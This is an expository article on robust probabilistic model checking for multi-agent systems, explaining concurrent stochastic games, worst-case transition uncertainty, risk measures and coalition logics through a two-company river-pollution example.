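# Adversarial agents and worst-case model perturbations in multi-agent verification

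## Models, strategies and guarantees in multi-agent verification

Multi-agent verification uses algorithms to decide whether some of the agents in a shared environment can guarantee a goal whatever the other agents do. The agents may be robots, vehicles, companies or computer programs. The main technique is model checking, in which an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement of the property it should have, and an algorithm decides whether the model has that property. Most realistic models include chance, since components fail and messages get lost, so the answer usually involves a probability. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, give the example of a drone that can reach its target safely with probability at least 95% regardless of what other aircraft do.

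Such a guarantee can fail because another agent behaves in a way the designers did not foresee, or because the model is wrong, for instance because its probability estimates are based on too little data. Researchers address both problems by requiring the guarantee to hold in the worst case, which combines the most damaging behaviour of the other agents with the most damaging model consistent with the evidence.

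Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date the earliest work on verifying systems with chance to the 1980s, when the main aim was to prove randomised algorithms correct. Later researchers extended the method to controller design, games between several agents, and models with uncertain probabilities. Work that combines games with uncertain probabilities is recent. He and Parker developed algorithms for the combination and built them into a software tool. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the computational complexity of the combined problem. The running example here, a polluted river, comes from their paper.

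### States, actions and chance

A state describes everything the model records about the system at one moment. The system moves from state to state in discrete steps, and a transition probability is the probability that a given state comes next.

A Markov chain, the simplest of these models, involves no choices. Each state has one probability distribution over next states, and the system moves according to it at every step, regardless of how it reached that state.

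A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a single decision-maker. In each state s, the agent picks an available action a, and chance then determines the next state. The transition function P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from s to s′ after action a. For each state s and available action a, these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with only one available action in each state.

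In a concurrent stochastic game, several agents choose their actions at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. The next state depends on the joint action, the list (a₁, …, aₙ) of what each of the n agents did, so the transition function has the form P(s, (a₁, …, aₙ), s′). Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, obtain simpler models as special cases. The game is turn-based if exactly one agent has a real choice in each state, and it is an MDP if that agent is the same in every state. Turn-based games are easier to solve, but they let later movers see what earlier movers did. According to Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, turn-based models of examples from robotics, computer security and communication protocols have deficiencies.

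### The river system

In an example from Berthon and colleagues, two companies share a river. At every step, each company either treats its wastewater (action t) or discharges it untreated (action d). The three states are low, normal and high water quality. The table lists every transition probability in the nominal model, which is the single best estimate before allowing for errors. When only one company treats its wastewater, the probabilities are the same whichever company it is.

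| Quality now | Both treat | One treats, one discharges | Both discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | high 1 | high 0.75, normal 0.25 | normal 1 |
| Normal | high 1 | high 0.5, low 0.5 | low 1 |
| Low | normal 1 | normal 0.25, low 0.75 | low 1 |

The next water level is certain when the companies take the same action. When their actions differ, a high or low level has a 0.75 probability of staying the same. A normal level always changes at the next step, whatever the companies do.

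### Strategies

A strategy maps every finite history an agent can observe to a probability distribution over the agent's available actions. Once every agent has a strategy, no choices remain and the game becomes a Markov chain, in which every finite path has a definite probability. This probability is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the agents pick the joint action and the probability of the transition that follows. For example, if company 1 always treats and company 2 always discharges, the path normal, low, normal, high has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

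"Always treat" is a memoryless strategy, because it uses no information about past states. "Treat unless the water has ever been low" needs one bit of memory. Berthon and colleagues represent finite memory as an automaton with a fixed number of internal modes. The automaton changes mode as observations come in and picks actions according to its mode. This is more powerful than remembering the last k states. In their demonstration, a coin toss sends the system through a blue state or a red one, then into a waiting state for a random time, and afterwards the agent must pick the colour that came up. Two modes are enough to always pick correctly, whereas a strategy that recalls only the last k states will sometimes fail, however large k is, because the wait can last longer than k steps.

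Strategies can also be deterministic, with one action after each history, or randomised. Deterministic memoryless strategies suffice for maximising the chance of reaching a target in an MDP or a turn-based game, but when agents choose simultaneously, the best strategy may have to be randomised. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which a player wants to win a round before the opponent does. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 achieves this with probability 1/2, whatever the opponent does. No deterministic strategy guarantees a probability above 0, because some opponent strategy beats it in every round.

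### Properties and thresholds

Most properties in this field are either reachability or safety properties. A reachability property holds on a path if the system reaches a target state, and is usually written with F (for "finally" or "eventually"), as in F high. A safety property holds if the system never enters a bad state, and is written with G (for "globally"), as in G ¬low, "the water is never low". Either kind can have a time limit, such as "within ten steps". A safety property is the negation of a reachability property, so the probability of never reaching low water is 1 minus the probability of reaching it.

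A threshold turns a property of single paths into a requirement on the whole system: the paths on which the property holds must have total probability at least p. In logics for reasoning about coalitions, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥p[φ] means that the agents in C can ensure this for property φ, whatever the others do. Berthon and colleagues mention buildings that share energy, where the goal is a probability of at least 0.8 that they never run low. Other requirements state that an agent lacks an ability. In one of their specifications, a network is secure if an attacker has no strategy that gains unauthorised access with probability at least 0.2.

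In the river example, suppose the water is normal and company 1 cannot count on company 2. By treating, company 1 can guarantee high water at the next step with probability at least 0.5, because the probability is 1 if company 2 also treats and 0.5 if it discharges. Given unlimited time, company 1 can guarantee with probability 1 that the water becomes high at some point. If it always treats, the probability of reaching high water within two steps is at least 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5) from low or normal water, and this chance recurs until the water becomes high. Company 1 cannot guarantee any positive probability of never seeing low water, so its guarantee for G ¬low is 0. If company 2 always discharges, the probability of low water within two steps is at least 0.125 from high or normal water, whatever company 1 does, so the water eventually becomes low with probability 1. If the two companies form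 a coalition and both always treat, they achieve both properties with certainty.

These figures of 0.5, 1 and 0 are values of the game, meaning the highest probability that a coalition can guarantee, or get arbitrarily close to, whatever its opponents do. Kwiatkowska and colleagues rely on the fact that games with finitely many states and actions are determined for such objectives, which means that this value equals the lowest probability to which the opponents can limit the coalition.

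### The robust guarantee

An agent in such a system can be uncertain about four things: chance events, the choices of other agents, the transition probabilities, and the current state. Chance events have probabilities. For example, when the companies act differently in normal water, high and low water are equally likely to follow. The model lists the options of other agents but assigns them no probabilities. The transition probabilities may be uncertain because people or machines have estimated them. Berthon and colleagues point to weather centres that publish different rain probabilities for the same place and time, and to learning systems that build a model of their environment from experience. The current state is uncertain when sensors are poor. A company whose sensor detects only whether the water is low cannot tell normal from high, and its strategy must prescribe the same behaviour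 after any two histories it cannot tell apart.

A robust guarantee takes account of all four. Let C be the coalition, the set of agents that choose their strategies together. Let σ be the coalition's joint strategy, τ the joint strategy of all the other agents, and U the uncertainty set, the set of transition functions that the true environment is assumed to lie in. From state s, coalition C robustly guarantees property φ with threshold p if

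∃σ ∀τ ∀P ∈ U : Prob(φ | s, σ, τ, P) ≥ p.

In words, the coalition has a strategy that makes the property hold with probability at least p for every strategy of the other agents and every model in the uncertainty set.

"There is a coalition strategy" means that one rule, fixed in advance, works in all the cases that follow. The rule may react to what the coalition observes, but it cannot assume which model is true or what the other agents intend. If the coalition has poor sensors, σ ranges only over strategies based on its observations. Berthon and colleagues also limit the coalition's memory, because with partial observation and unlimited memory no algorithm can decide in general whether such a strategy exists.

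A guarantee that σ succeeds for every strategy of the other agents includes the strategy that counters σ best. This is useful even when the others aren't malicious, because the guarantee also covers agents that are careless, broken or helpful. Berthon and colleagues put no limit on the opponents' memory, so a coalition with little memory must succeed against opponents with any amount of it.

"For every model in the uncertainty set" likewise requires the guarantee to hold for all transition probabilities in the set U, with no averaging over more and less plausible models. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of U, which may consist of intervals around the nominal probabilities or have a more complicated shape. A larger set protects against more errors, but the threshold that the coalition can guarantee over it is the same or lower. If this quantifier came before "there is a coalition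 strategy", the coalition could use a different strategy for each model, which is a weaker requirement.

Only chance is averaged out, inside Prob, once σ, τ and P have settled everything else.

Many researchers picture the last quantifier as a player. Suilen and colleagues describe an MDP with uncertain probabilities as a game between the agent and an adversary by the name of nature. The agent picks an action, nature picks the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set so as to do the most harm, and chance picks the next state. Nobody believes that rivers bear grudges. The fiction is useful because a threshold that holds for nature's most harmful choice holds for every other model in the set, including the true one if it is there. In a game between two opposed sides, He and Parker put nature on the side of the opponent. They define the robust value for player 1 as

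sup over σ, inf over τ, inf over P ∈ U, of E[X | s, σ, τ, P],

where X is the quantity that player 1 wants to be large. For a reachability property X is 1 on paths that reach the target and 0 on the rest, so its expected value E[X] is the probability of reaching it. "Sup" and "inf" stand for the largest and smallest values that the player in question can achieve or approach.

In one variant of the river, Berthon and colleagues let every transition probability differ from the nominal one by up to 0.05. When only company 1 treats, nature can then lower the chance of moving from normal to high water from 0.5 to 0.45. Company 1's robust value for high water at the next step is therefore 0.45, so it can no longer guarantee this with threshold 0.5. For the two companies together, the value drops from 1 to 0.95. Company 1 can still guarantee high water at some point with probability 1, because if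 it always treats, low water turns normal with probability at least 0.2 and normal water turns high with probability at least 0.45, and it can keep trying until it succeeds.

### Proof and sampling

A model checker works through all the cases in the model. For example, it can find the highest probability that company 1 can guarantee of normal water becoming high within three steps in the nominal river. The algorithm works backwards from the point where no steps are left, when the probability is 1 if the water is already high and 0 otherwise. For each state, it computes the result of every joint action and takes company 2's most harmful reply to company 1's best action, which here is always to treat. With one step left, company 1 can secure a probability of 0.5 from normal water and 0 from low. With two steps left, the figures are 0.5 and 0.125, and with three, normal water gives 0.5 + 0.5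 × 0.125 = 0.5625. Because each round allows for both of company 2's actions in every state, this arithmetic proves, without listing company 2's strategies one by one, that company 1 can secure 0.5625 against all of them, including those with memory or random choices.

Simulation, by contrast, generates random runs of the model and counts how often the property holds. This requires first fixing a strategy for company 2 and a transition function. Suppose that company 2 tosses a fair coin at each step while company 1 always treats. The observed frequency of high water one step after normal will settle near 0.75, and more runs will not show that company 1 can guarantee only 0.5.

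Even for fixed strategies and a fixed model, a sample yields an estimate with a margin of error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) review how many runs a trustworthy estimate takes in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. One classic bound is k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where k is the number of runs, ε the margin of error and δ the acceptable probability that the true value lies outside the margin. With δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445 runs and a margin of 0.001 about 1.8 million. Budde and colleagues also found that many existing tools use textbook approximations that miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level permits.

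Simulation still has advantages. It needs very little memory, and Budde and colleagues note that it can easily beat exhaustive tools in competitions that accept statistical answers. Kwiatkowska and colleagues observe in their survey that it works best on Markov chains, which have no open choices to resolve. Multi-agent guarantees are harder to check by simulation because they make "for every" claims, and a sample may miss rare combinations of choices and chance that exhaustive analysis can find. Parker cites an energy management protocol in which model checking exposed weaknesses that appear when some participants behave selfishly, and showed that a simple incentive scheme helps.

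However, the proof applies only to the model. If company 1's real chance of turning normal water high is 0.3, the true river lies outside the uncertainty set in the example above, and the guarantee of 0.45 does not apply to it. The computation can also go wrong. For properties without a time limit, tools typically repeat the backward calculation until the figures almost stop changing. Budde and colleagues recall that this stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results. Researchers have since found sound replacements for many kinds of model.

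## How adversarial uncertainty differs from random uncertainty

A robust guarantee does not depend on probabilities for the choices of the other agents and nature. An engineer who has such probabilities can average over the choices instead, which usually gives a higher figure but requires more assumptions.

Let V(σ, y) be the probability that strategy σ achieves the goal when some unknown quantity takes the value y. The unknown might be another agent's action, a transition probability or the strength of the wind. Under stochastic uncertainty, a probability distribution μ describes y, and the strategy's score is the average

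Σ μ(y) V(σ, y), summed over all values of y.

Under adversarial uncertainty, its score is the minimum

min over y of V(σ, y).

The minimum over y cannot exceed the average under any distribution μ. It equals the lowest such average, because μ can put all its weight on the worst value of y. A worst-case guarantee therefore holds under every distribution, including those that shift when the agent changes its strategy. This matters if y is chosen by someone who observes the agent. Averaging over a fixed μ means assuming that the frequencies of y stay the same whatever the agent does.

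### The river under four assumptions

Suppose again that the water is normal and company 1 treats its wastewater, hoping for high water at the next step. The chance of high water is 0.5 if company 2 is hostile and discharges. If company 2 instead flips a fair coin to decide whether to discharge, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

In Berthon and colleagues' variant, with errors of up to 0.05, the figure falls to 0.45 against a hostile company 2. Against the coin-flipping company, it becomes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70.

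| Transition probabilities | Company 2 flips a fair coin | Company 2 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case errors of up to 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The figure of 0.70 combines the two treatments, because it comes from averaging over company 2's action and minimising over the transition probabilities. If company 2 discharges with probability q, the chance of high water is 1 − 0.5q in the nominal model and 0.95 − 0.5q with worst-case errors. A hostile company 2 corresponds to q = 1. If a regulator required a chance of at least 0.6, the verdict would depend only on how company 2 is modelled, since company 1 would pass in both rows against the coin-flipper and fail in both rows against the hostile company.

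Treating is company 1's best action in all four cases, and the assumptions only change the estimate of how well it works. In other games, the assumptions also change the strategy. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player who models the opponent as picking moves uniformly at random will judge always playing rock to be as good as any other strategy, but it guarantees nothing against an opponent who notices the habit.

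Lecture slides from PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the model is exactly right, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is right. These terms describe where uncertainty comes from but don't specify how to treat it. An engineer can give an unknown model parameter a prior, which is a distribution expressing beliefs before any observation, or can assume the worst case.

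### A coin of unknown bias

Someone tosses a coin twice, and its success probability is either 0.4 or 0.6. The chance of two successes depends on how that probability is determined.

If the coin's bias is drawn at random again before each toss, with equal probabilities, each toss succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and two successes have probability 0.25. The coin is indistinguishable from a fair one by any experiment. The transition probabilities of a Markov chain describe this kind of noise, which is redrawn at every step.

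If the bias is chosen at random only once and both tosses share it, the probability of two successes is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The tosses are no longer independent. A success on the first toss raises the probability that the bias is 0.6 from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises the probability of a second success from 0.5 to 0.52.

Without a prior, we can guarantee only a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. This holds whether the bias is fixed or can change between tosses, because 0.4 is the worst value in both cases. The two cases differ if the goal is a success followed by a failure. A fixed bias p then gives p(1 − p), which is 0.24 whether p is 0.4 or 0.6. A bias that can change may be 0.4 on the first toss and 0.6 on the second, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The PRISM slides derive the same two figures for a bias anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and describe 0.16 as too conservative for a model in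 which one parameter governs both steps. Suilen and colleagues call these two assumptions about nature static and dynamic uncertainty.

| How the bias comes about | Two successes | Success, then failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance draws it before each toss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance draws it once | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Fixed, no prior, worst case | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Can change, no prior, worst case | 0.16 | 0.16 |

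The small relative difference between 0.25 and 0.26 grows with the number of tosses. The probability of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024 if chance draws the bias before each toss, about 1 in 325 if it draws the bias once, and about 1 in 165 in the worst case. An engineer who models a shared cause, such as a bad batch of components, as independent noise at each step will therefore underestimate the probability of a long run of failures, in this example by a factor of about three.

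### Sampling models and bounding the share that fail

Sometimes nobody can write down the distribution of the unknown parameters, but people can sample from it. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drone that carries a payload across a valley. The wind differs from day to day, and historical records supply samples of it. The drone cannot meet its requirement in all possible weather, because no strategy works in certain rare storms. The paper therefore computes the satisfaction probability, the probability that randomly drawn weather yields an MDP in which some strategy meets the requirement.

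The method draws N sets of parameter values, solves each of the N resulting MDPs with an ordinary model checker, and records the worst result. The number of samples determines a bound on how often a new day will be worse than the worst sampled day. Let t be any number between 0 and 1. If fewer than a share t of all days do at least as well as the worst sampled day, then all N samples must have come from the best share t of days, which has probability at most tᴺ. Setting tᴺ equal to 1 − β shows that, with confidence β, at least a share (1 − β)^(1/N) of days will do at least as well as the worst sampled day. At 99% confidence, this share is 0.631 for ten samples and 0.955 for a hundred.

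Often the requirement is fixed before sampling, and some samples violate it. A second theorem covers this case with a somewhat weaker bound. If 20 of 100 samples violate the requirement, the satisfaction probability is at least 0.622 with 99% confidence, although 80% of the samples satisfied it. In both theorems, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states or parameters, but each run of the model checker takes longer on a larger model.

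Badings and colleagues tested the method on a drone model with about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters, using 5,000 samples. The drone had to reach its target safely with probability at least 0.9. When all weather conditions were equally likely, it could meet this requirement on at least 90.6% of days, with 99.99% confidence. When the wind was twice as likely to push the drone in one particular direction, the share of days fell to about 77%. The 0.9 refers to chance within a single day, the 90.6% to variation between days, and the 99.99% to uncertainty from sampling.

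The guarantee assumes that the operator can observe the weather before choosing a strategy, so the strategy may differ from day to day. This is weaker than a robust guarantee, in which one strategy must work for every model. If the drone must learn the wind conditions as it flies, the task becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the agent does not see the full state. Such problems are much harder to solve.

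*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) removed the need for a separate strategy for each model. Its method also works when the sampled environments are unknown and the engineer has only recorded runs from each. The method trains a single strategy on one half of the environments. For each environment in the other half, it computes a lower bound on that strategy's performance, using intervals that contain the true transition probabilities with high confidence. It then gives a performance level and a bound on the violation risk, which is the probability that the strategy will perform below that level in a new environment.

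In the drone benchmark, with 300 environments held back for verification, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.7100, while the true probability in the worst of those environments was 0.7110. The bound on the violation risk was 2.7% at 99% confidence, and the measured risk was 0.3%. The formula for fully known models would give a bound of 1.5% for 300 samples. A user can discard the worst samples as outliers, which may raise the guaranteed performance but weakens the bound on the risk. Discarding five samples raised the bound to 5.2% and the measured risk to 2.3%, and discarding ten raised them to 7.5% and 5.7%.

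All these bounds require independent samples from the distribution that the system will meet in use. Records of past winds satisfy this if the climate is stable, but records of past attacks do not if the attackers can read the strategy and adapt to it.

### Risk measures as partial worst cases

A violation risk of 3% does not measure how far the system falls short of its guarantee in those 3% of cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the shortfall into account. For a quantity X that should be large and a fraction λ between 0 and 1, CVaR is the average of X over the worst fraction λ of outcomes. With λ = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as λ shrinks toward 0 it approaches the worst outcome that has positive probability.

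CVaR is also a worst case in its own right, over a limited set of distributions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, gives the formula

CVaR(X) = min of E′[X] over all distributions P′ with P′(ω) ≤ P(ω)/λ for every outcome ω,

where P is the nominal distribution and E′ the average under P′. An imaginary adversary reweights the outcomes to do the most harm, but may not multiply the probability of any outcome by more than 1/λ.

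In the river example, suppose company 2 flips a fair coin to decide whether to discharge. Let X be company 1's chance of high water after the flip, which is 1 if company 2 doesn't discharge and 0.5 if it does. With λ = 0.8, the adversary may raise the probability that company 2 discharges from 0.5 to at most 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the CVaR of X is 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.6875. With λ = 0.5, the adversary can make company 2 discharge with certainty, and the CVaR falls to 0.5, the value when company 2 is hostile.

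The equivalence covers the family of coherent risk measures. A measure is coherent if it meets four conditions: (1) a quantity that is at least as good as another in every outcome never scores lower, (2) adding a fixed amount to X adds the same amount to its score, (3) multiplying X by a positive number multiplies its score by that number, and (4) a mixture of two quantities scores at least the corresponding mixture of their scores. When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure is a worst-case average over some convex set of distributions. This set contains only P for the ordinary average and all distributions for the full worst case.

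Other measures penalize the adversary's changes instead of setting a fixed limit on them. The entropic risk measure, −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)] for λ > 0, equals the lowest value the adversary can achieve for E′[X] plus a penalty. The penalty is 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P′ departs from P. In the river example, λ = 2 gives about 0.69.

With CVaR and the entropic measure, the adversary can only reweight outcomes that are possible under the nominal model. If the engineer assigned zero probability to an attack, the adversary cannot raise that probability.

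When a system runs for many steps, the limit of 1/λ applies to whole paths, so what the adversary can do late in the run depends on how much it has already changed the probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that this yields uncertain transition probabilities that depend on history and are linked across states, which usually makes the optimisation difficult. Applying the risk measure afresh at every step avoids the link between states but is more pessimistic. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice and the goal is at least one success, which has probability 0.75. Over whole paths, CVaR with λ = 0.5 lets the adversary double the probability of two failures from 0.25 to 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Applied at each toss, it lets the adversary double the probability of failure from 0.5 to 1 both times, so the score is 0.

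### Known errors in a hostile environment

*The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* by Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combines both kinds of uncertainty in a single model. The term "trembling hand" comes from game theory, where it describes players who occasionally make unintended moves. In the model, the agent sometimes issues the wrong instruction, with known probabilities that depend on the state and the intended action. For example, an agent that intends action a might issue a with probability 0.9 and two other actions with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. The environment carries out whatever instruction it receives.

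If the environment responds to each instruction in only one way, the errors are the only uncertainty and the problem is an ordinary MDP. If the environment has several possible responses, Yu and colleagues treat it as an adversary. Their model is an MDP with set-valued transitions, in which chance selects a set of possible next states and the adversary picks one state from the set. Let err(a′) be the probability that the agent issues a′ when it intends a, and F(s, a′) the set of states that can follow. The value of state s, the highest probability of success that the agent can guarantee from there, is

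V(s) = max over a of Σ err(a′) × [min over s′ in F(s, a′) of V(s′)],

with the sum running over all actions a′ the agent might issue, and with the state including the progress made towards the goal so far. The sum averages over the agent's own slips, and the minimum inside it covers the environment's responses. Yu and colleagues tested the method on a robot that assembles an arch from blocks and may pick up the wrong block or put one in the wrong place. Doing nothing carries no risk of error, so the best plan depends on how reliable each action is as well as on where it leads.

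The river behaves similarly if company 1's treatment plant fails 10% of the time, causing the company to discharge by mistake. The river's chance of moving from normal to high water is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45 against a hostile company 2 and 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 against the coin-flipper. Worst-case errors of 0.05 in the transition probabilities give the same figures, but this is a coincidence of this state. From low water, with company 2 discharging, the chance of returning to normal is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 with the faulty plant and 0.20 with worst-case errors.

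### The cost of the wrong treatment

Averaging suits unknowns that have measured frequencies and do not react to the agent's strategy, such as sensor noise or lost messages. It makes full use of the data, and over many runs the average describes what the operator will experience. However, it gives false assurance when applied to an attacker. Suppose records show that company 2 discharges on half of all days, and company 1 uses them to promise the regulator high water with probability 0.75. If company 2 later gains from embarrassing company 1, it can discharge every day. The probability of high water then drops to 0.5, even though the records were accurate.

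Even a correct prior over a fixed unknown gives an average that may not hold for any single system. The 0.26 chance of two successes is an average over many coins. Someone with one coin has a chance of either 0.16 or 0.36, and tossing it more will not bring the result closer to 0.26. An operator who will use only one system and cannot tolerate a bad one therefore has reason to consider the worst case or CVaR.

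Worst-case analysis suits opponents who can observe and respond, and unknowns for which there are no usable data. Applied to measured noise, it can reject sound systems. Company 1's guarantee that the water eventually becomes high depends on a favourable random outcome occurring sooner or later. If an engineer instead lets an adversary choose among all the transitions that have positive probability, the adversary can keep low water low for ever while company 2 is discharging, and the guaranteed probability falls from 1 to 0. The same would happen to any protocol that handles lost messages by resending them. Badings and colleagues describe a milder version of this mistake in network verification, where a model lets the rate of message loss depend on whether the protocol is probing the channel or sending data. The real rate does not depend on this, so the verifier may fail to establish a quality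 of service that the protocol in fact provides.

Many systems need both treatments for different parts, or for the same part at different times. The PRISM slides include a surveillance drone that a human operator partly controls. In one study of monitoring tasks, operators' response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial value. Such data support a random model of the operator's lapses. The operator may also redirect the drone in response to unforeseen events. The designers model these decisions instead as a game in which the drone's strategy must work against everything the operator might do.

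A model can make even a genuine opponent too strong. Another case study in the PRISM slides models investors in a futures market that is partly random and partly adversarial, since the market can bar them from trading. The slides mark the turn-based version of this game as too pessimistic because its adversary is unrealistic. In a real market, neither side gets to see the other's choice before making its own.

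## Agents as adversaries

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what groups of agents can achieve. Their central operator requires a group's guarantee to hold whatever the other agents do, and this alone makes those agents hostile in a model.

### The coalition operator

Older temporal logics let an engineer require that a property hold in all runs of a system or in at least one. Neither requirement suits an agent that controls only some of the choices. The first covers even runs in which the agent itself chooses badly, and the second may be met only with the other agents' help. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL, a logic that covers the cases in between. In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in the set A can force ψ to come true, whatever the other agents do.

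The definition uses a game between two imaginary players. In each round, a protagonist chooses a move for every agent in A, and an antagonist then chooses a move for every other agent. Together, the moves determine the next state, with no element of chance. The protagonist wins if the resulting infinite run satisfies ψ, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the protagonist has a winning strategy from that state.

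Let S be a set of deterministic strategies, one for each agent in A, and let out(q, S) be the set of all runs from state q in which the agents in A follow S and the others do anything. Then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in q if and only if there is an S such that every run in out(q, S) satisfies ψ. This means that some run from q satisfies ψ if A contains all agents, and that every run from q does if A is empty.

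A single antagonist controls all the agents outside the coalition, so the definition treats them as a perfectly coordinated team, even if the real agents have never communicated. The definition also gives them no goals or payoffs, so they can oppose the coalition without having a reason to.

To show how ATL differs from older logics, Alur and colleagues use a protocol that keeps copies of shared memory consistent across several processors. Engineers had verified that it is always possible for a given processor to eventually read and write, but this may depend on the other processors' cooperation. The corresponding ATL formula requires that the processor can gain access to the memory whatever the others do.

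In another example, a train asks a controller for permission to enter a railway crossing, and the controller can grant, deny or delay the request. Together they can ensure that the train enters, but the train cannot ensure this alone, because the antagonist can make the controller refuse forever, although no real controller has an interest in doing so.

An algorithm can check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal by working backwards. It starts with the set of goal states and adds every state from which the agents in A have a joint move that leads into the set whatever the others do. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. The running time grows linearly with the number of transitions in the model. Checking ATL\*, an extension that allows arbitrary combinations of temporal requirements, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

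The probabilistic version of the operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥p[ψ], belongs to the logic rPATL. A companion operator, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩R, handles expected totals such as profit, damage or energy use. In *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues define both by merging the coalition into one player and everyone else into a single opponent. Unlike in ATL, strategies may be random, which matters when agents choose at the same time.

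### Choosing at the same time

Suppose two players each pick the number 1 or 2 without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 wants the numbers to match. The table shows player 1's probability of success.

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 picks 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each of player 1's fixed choices guarantees 0, because player 2 might pick the other number. Neither of player 2's fixed choices rules out a match. Alur and colleagues use a game of this form to show that one side can be unable to enforce a property even when the other side cannot prevent it. In turn-based games without chance, one side can always force the outcome it wants. If the players took turns in this game, whoever moved second would win.

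When both players can randomise, the highest probability of a match that player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest that player 2 can hold player 1 to. If player 1 picks 1 with probability x, the players match with probability x when player 2 picks 1 and 1 − x when player 2 picks 2. Player 1 can guarantee only the smaller of these, which is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. Player 2 can likewise hold player 1 to 0.5 by tossing a fair coin, so 0.5 is the value of the game.

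The guarantee of 0.5 holds even if player 2 knows that player 1 is tossing a fair coin, but it fails if player 2 can see how the coin lands. In ATL, the antagonist replies to the protagonist's actual move, so the protagonist would gain nothing by randomising. The opponent in a probabilistic model with simultaneous choice is therefore weaker, because it may know the strategy but not the outcome of the current random choice.

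An engineer cannot use a list of a system's possible runs to distinguish an opponent that chooses independently from one that can react within the same step. Alur and colleagues describe a process that sets a variable x while its environment sets a variable y. In one version, the environment chooses y independently of the process's choice of x in the same step. In another, its choice can depend on the new value of x. Both versions have the same possible runs, but only in the second can the environment ensure that x and y stay equal forever.

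Merging a coalition into a single player also gives its members a shared source of randomness that their opponents cannot see. Suppose two allies and an opponent each pick 1 or 2, and the allies win if they pick the same number and the opponent picks the other. With a shared secret coin, the allies always match and win with probability 0.5. If each ally tosses a separate coin, they can guarantee a probability of only 0.25. The coalition operator in rPATL gives the higher figure, so it overstates what allies can achieve when they have neither a private channel nor random numbers shared in advance.

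The opponents gain nothing from shared randomness in such games, because once the coalition has fixed its strategy, some deterministic reply is at least as harmful as any randomized one. The opponents do benefit from coordinating their deterministic choices.

### A matrix game at every state

A table of payoffs like the one above defines a matrix game, in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 1 wants the entry to be large. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that every such game has a value v: player 1 has a mixture of rows that guarantees an average of at least v, and player 2 has a mixture of columns that keeps the average down to v. Let zᵢⱼ be the entry in row i and column j, and pᵢ the probability with which player 1 picks row i. A computer finds the value by solving a linear programme:

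maximise v subject to p₁z₁ⱼ + … + pₗzₗⱼ ≥ v for every column j,

where the probabilities p₁, …, pₗ are at least 0 and sum to 1. There is one constraint for each of player 2's actions, and together they cover all of player 2's mixtures as well.

The best mixed strategy often assigns unequal probabilities to the available actions. In one of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' case studies, an attacker chooses an attack while a defender chooses which detection library to run, and each library detects only certain attacks. As a made-up example, suppose there are two attacks, which do damage of 3 and 1 if undetected, and two libraries, each detecting a different one. If the defender runs the library against the larger attack with probability x, the expected damage is 3(1 − x) from the larger attack and x from the smaller. These are equal at x = 0.75, so the defender can limit the expected damage to 0.75.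 An attacker who can see which library is running can always do damage of at least 1.

In a game with many steps, the entries of the matrix have to account for the future. For each state s and pair of actions (a, b), the algorithm computes

Z(a, b) = Σ P(s, (a, b), s′) V(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where V(s′) is the current estimate of the value of s′. The value of the matrix game Z then becomes the new estimate for s. In turn-based games, the algorithm takes a simple maximum or minimum at this point instead.

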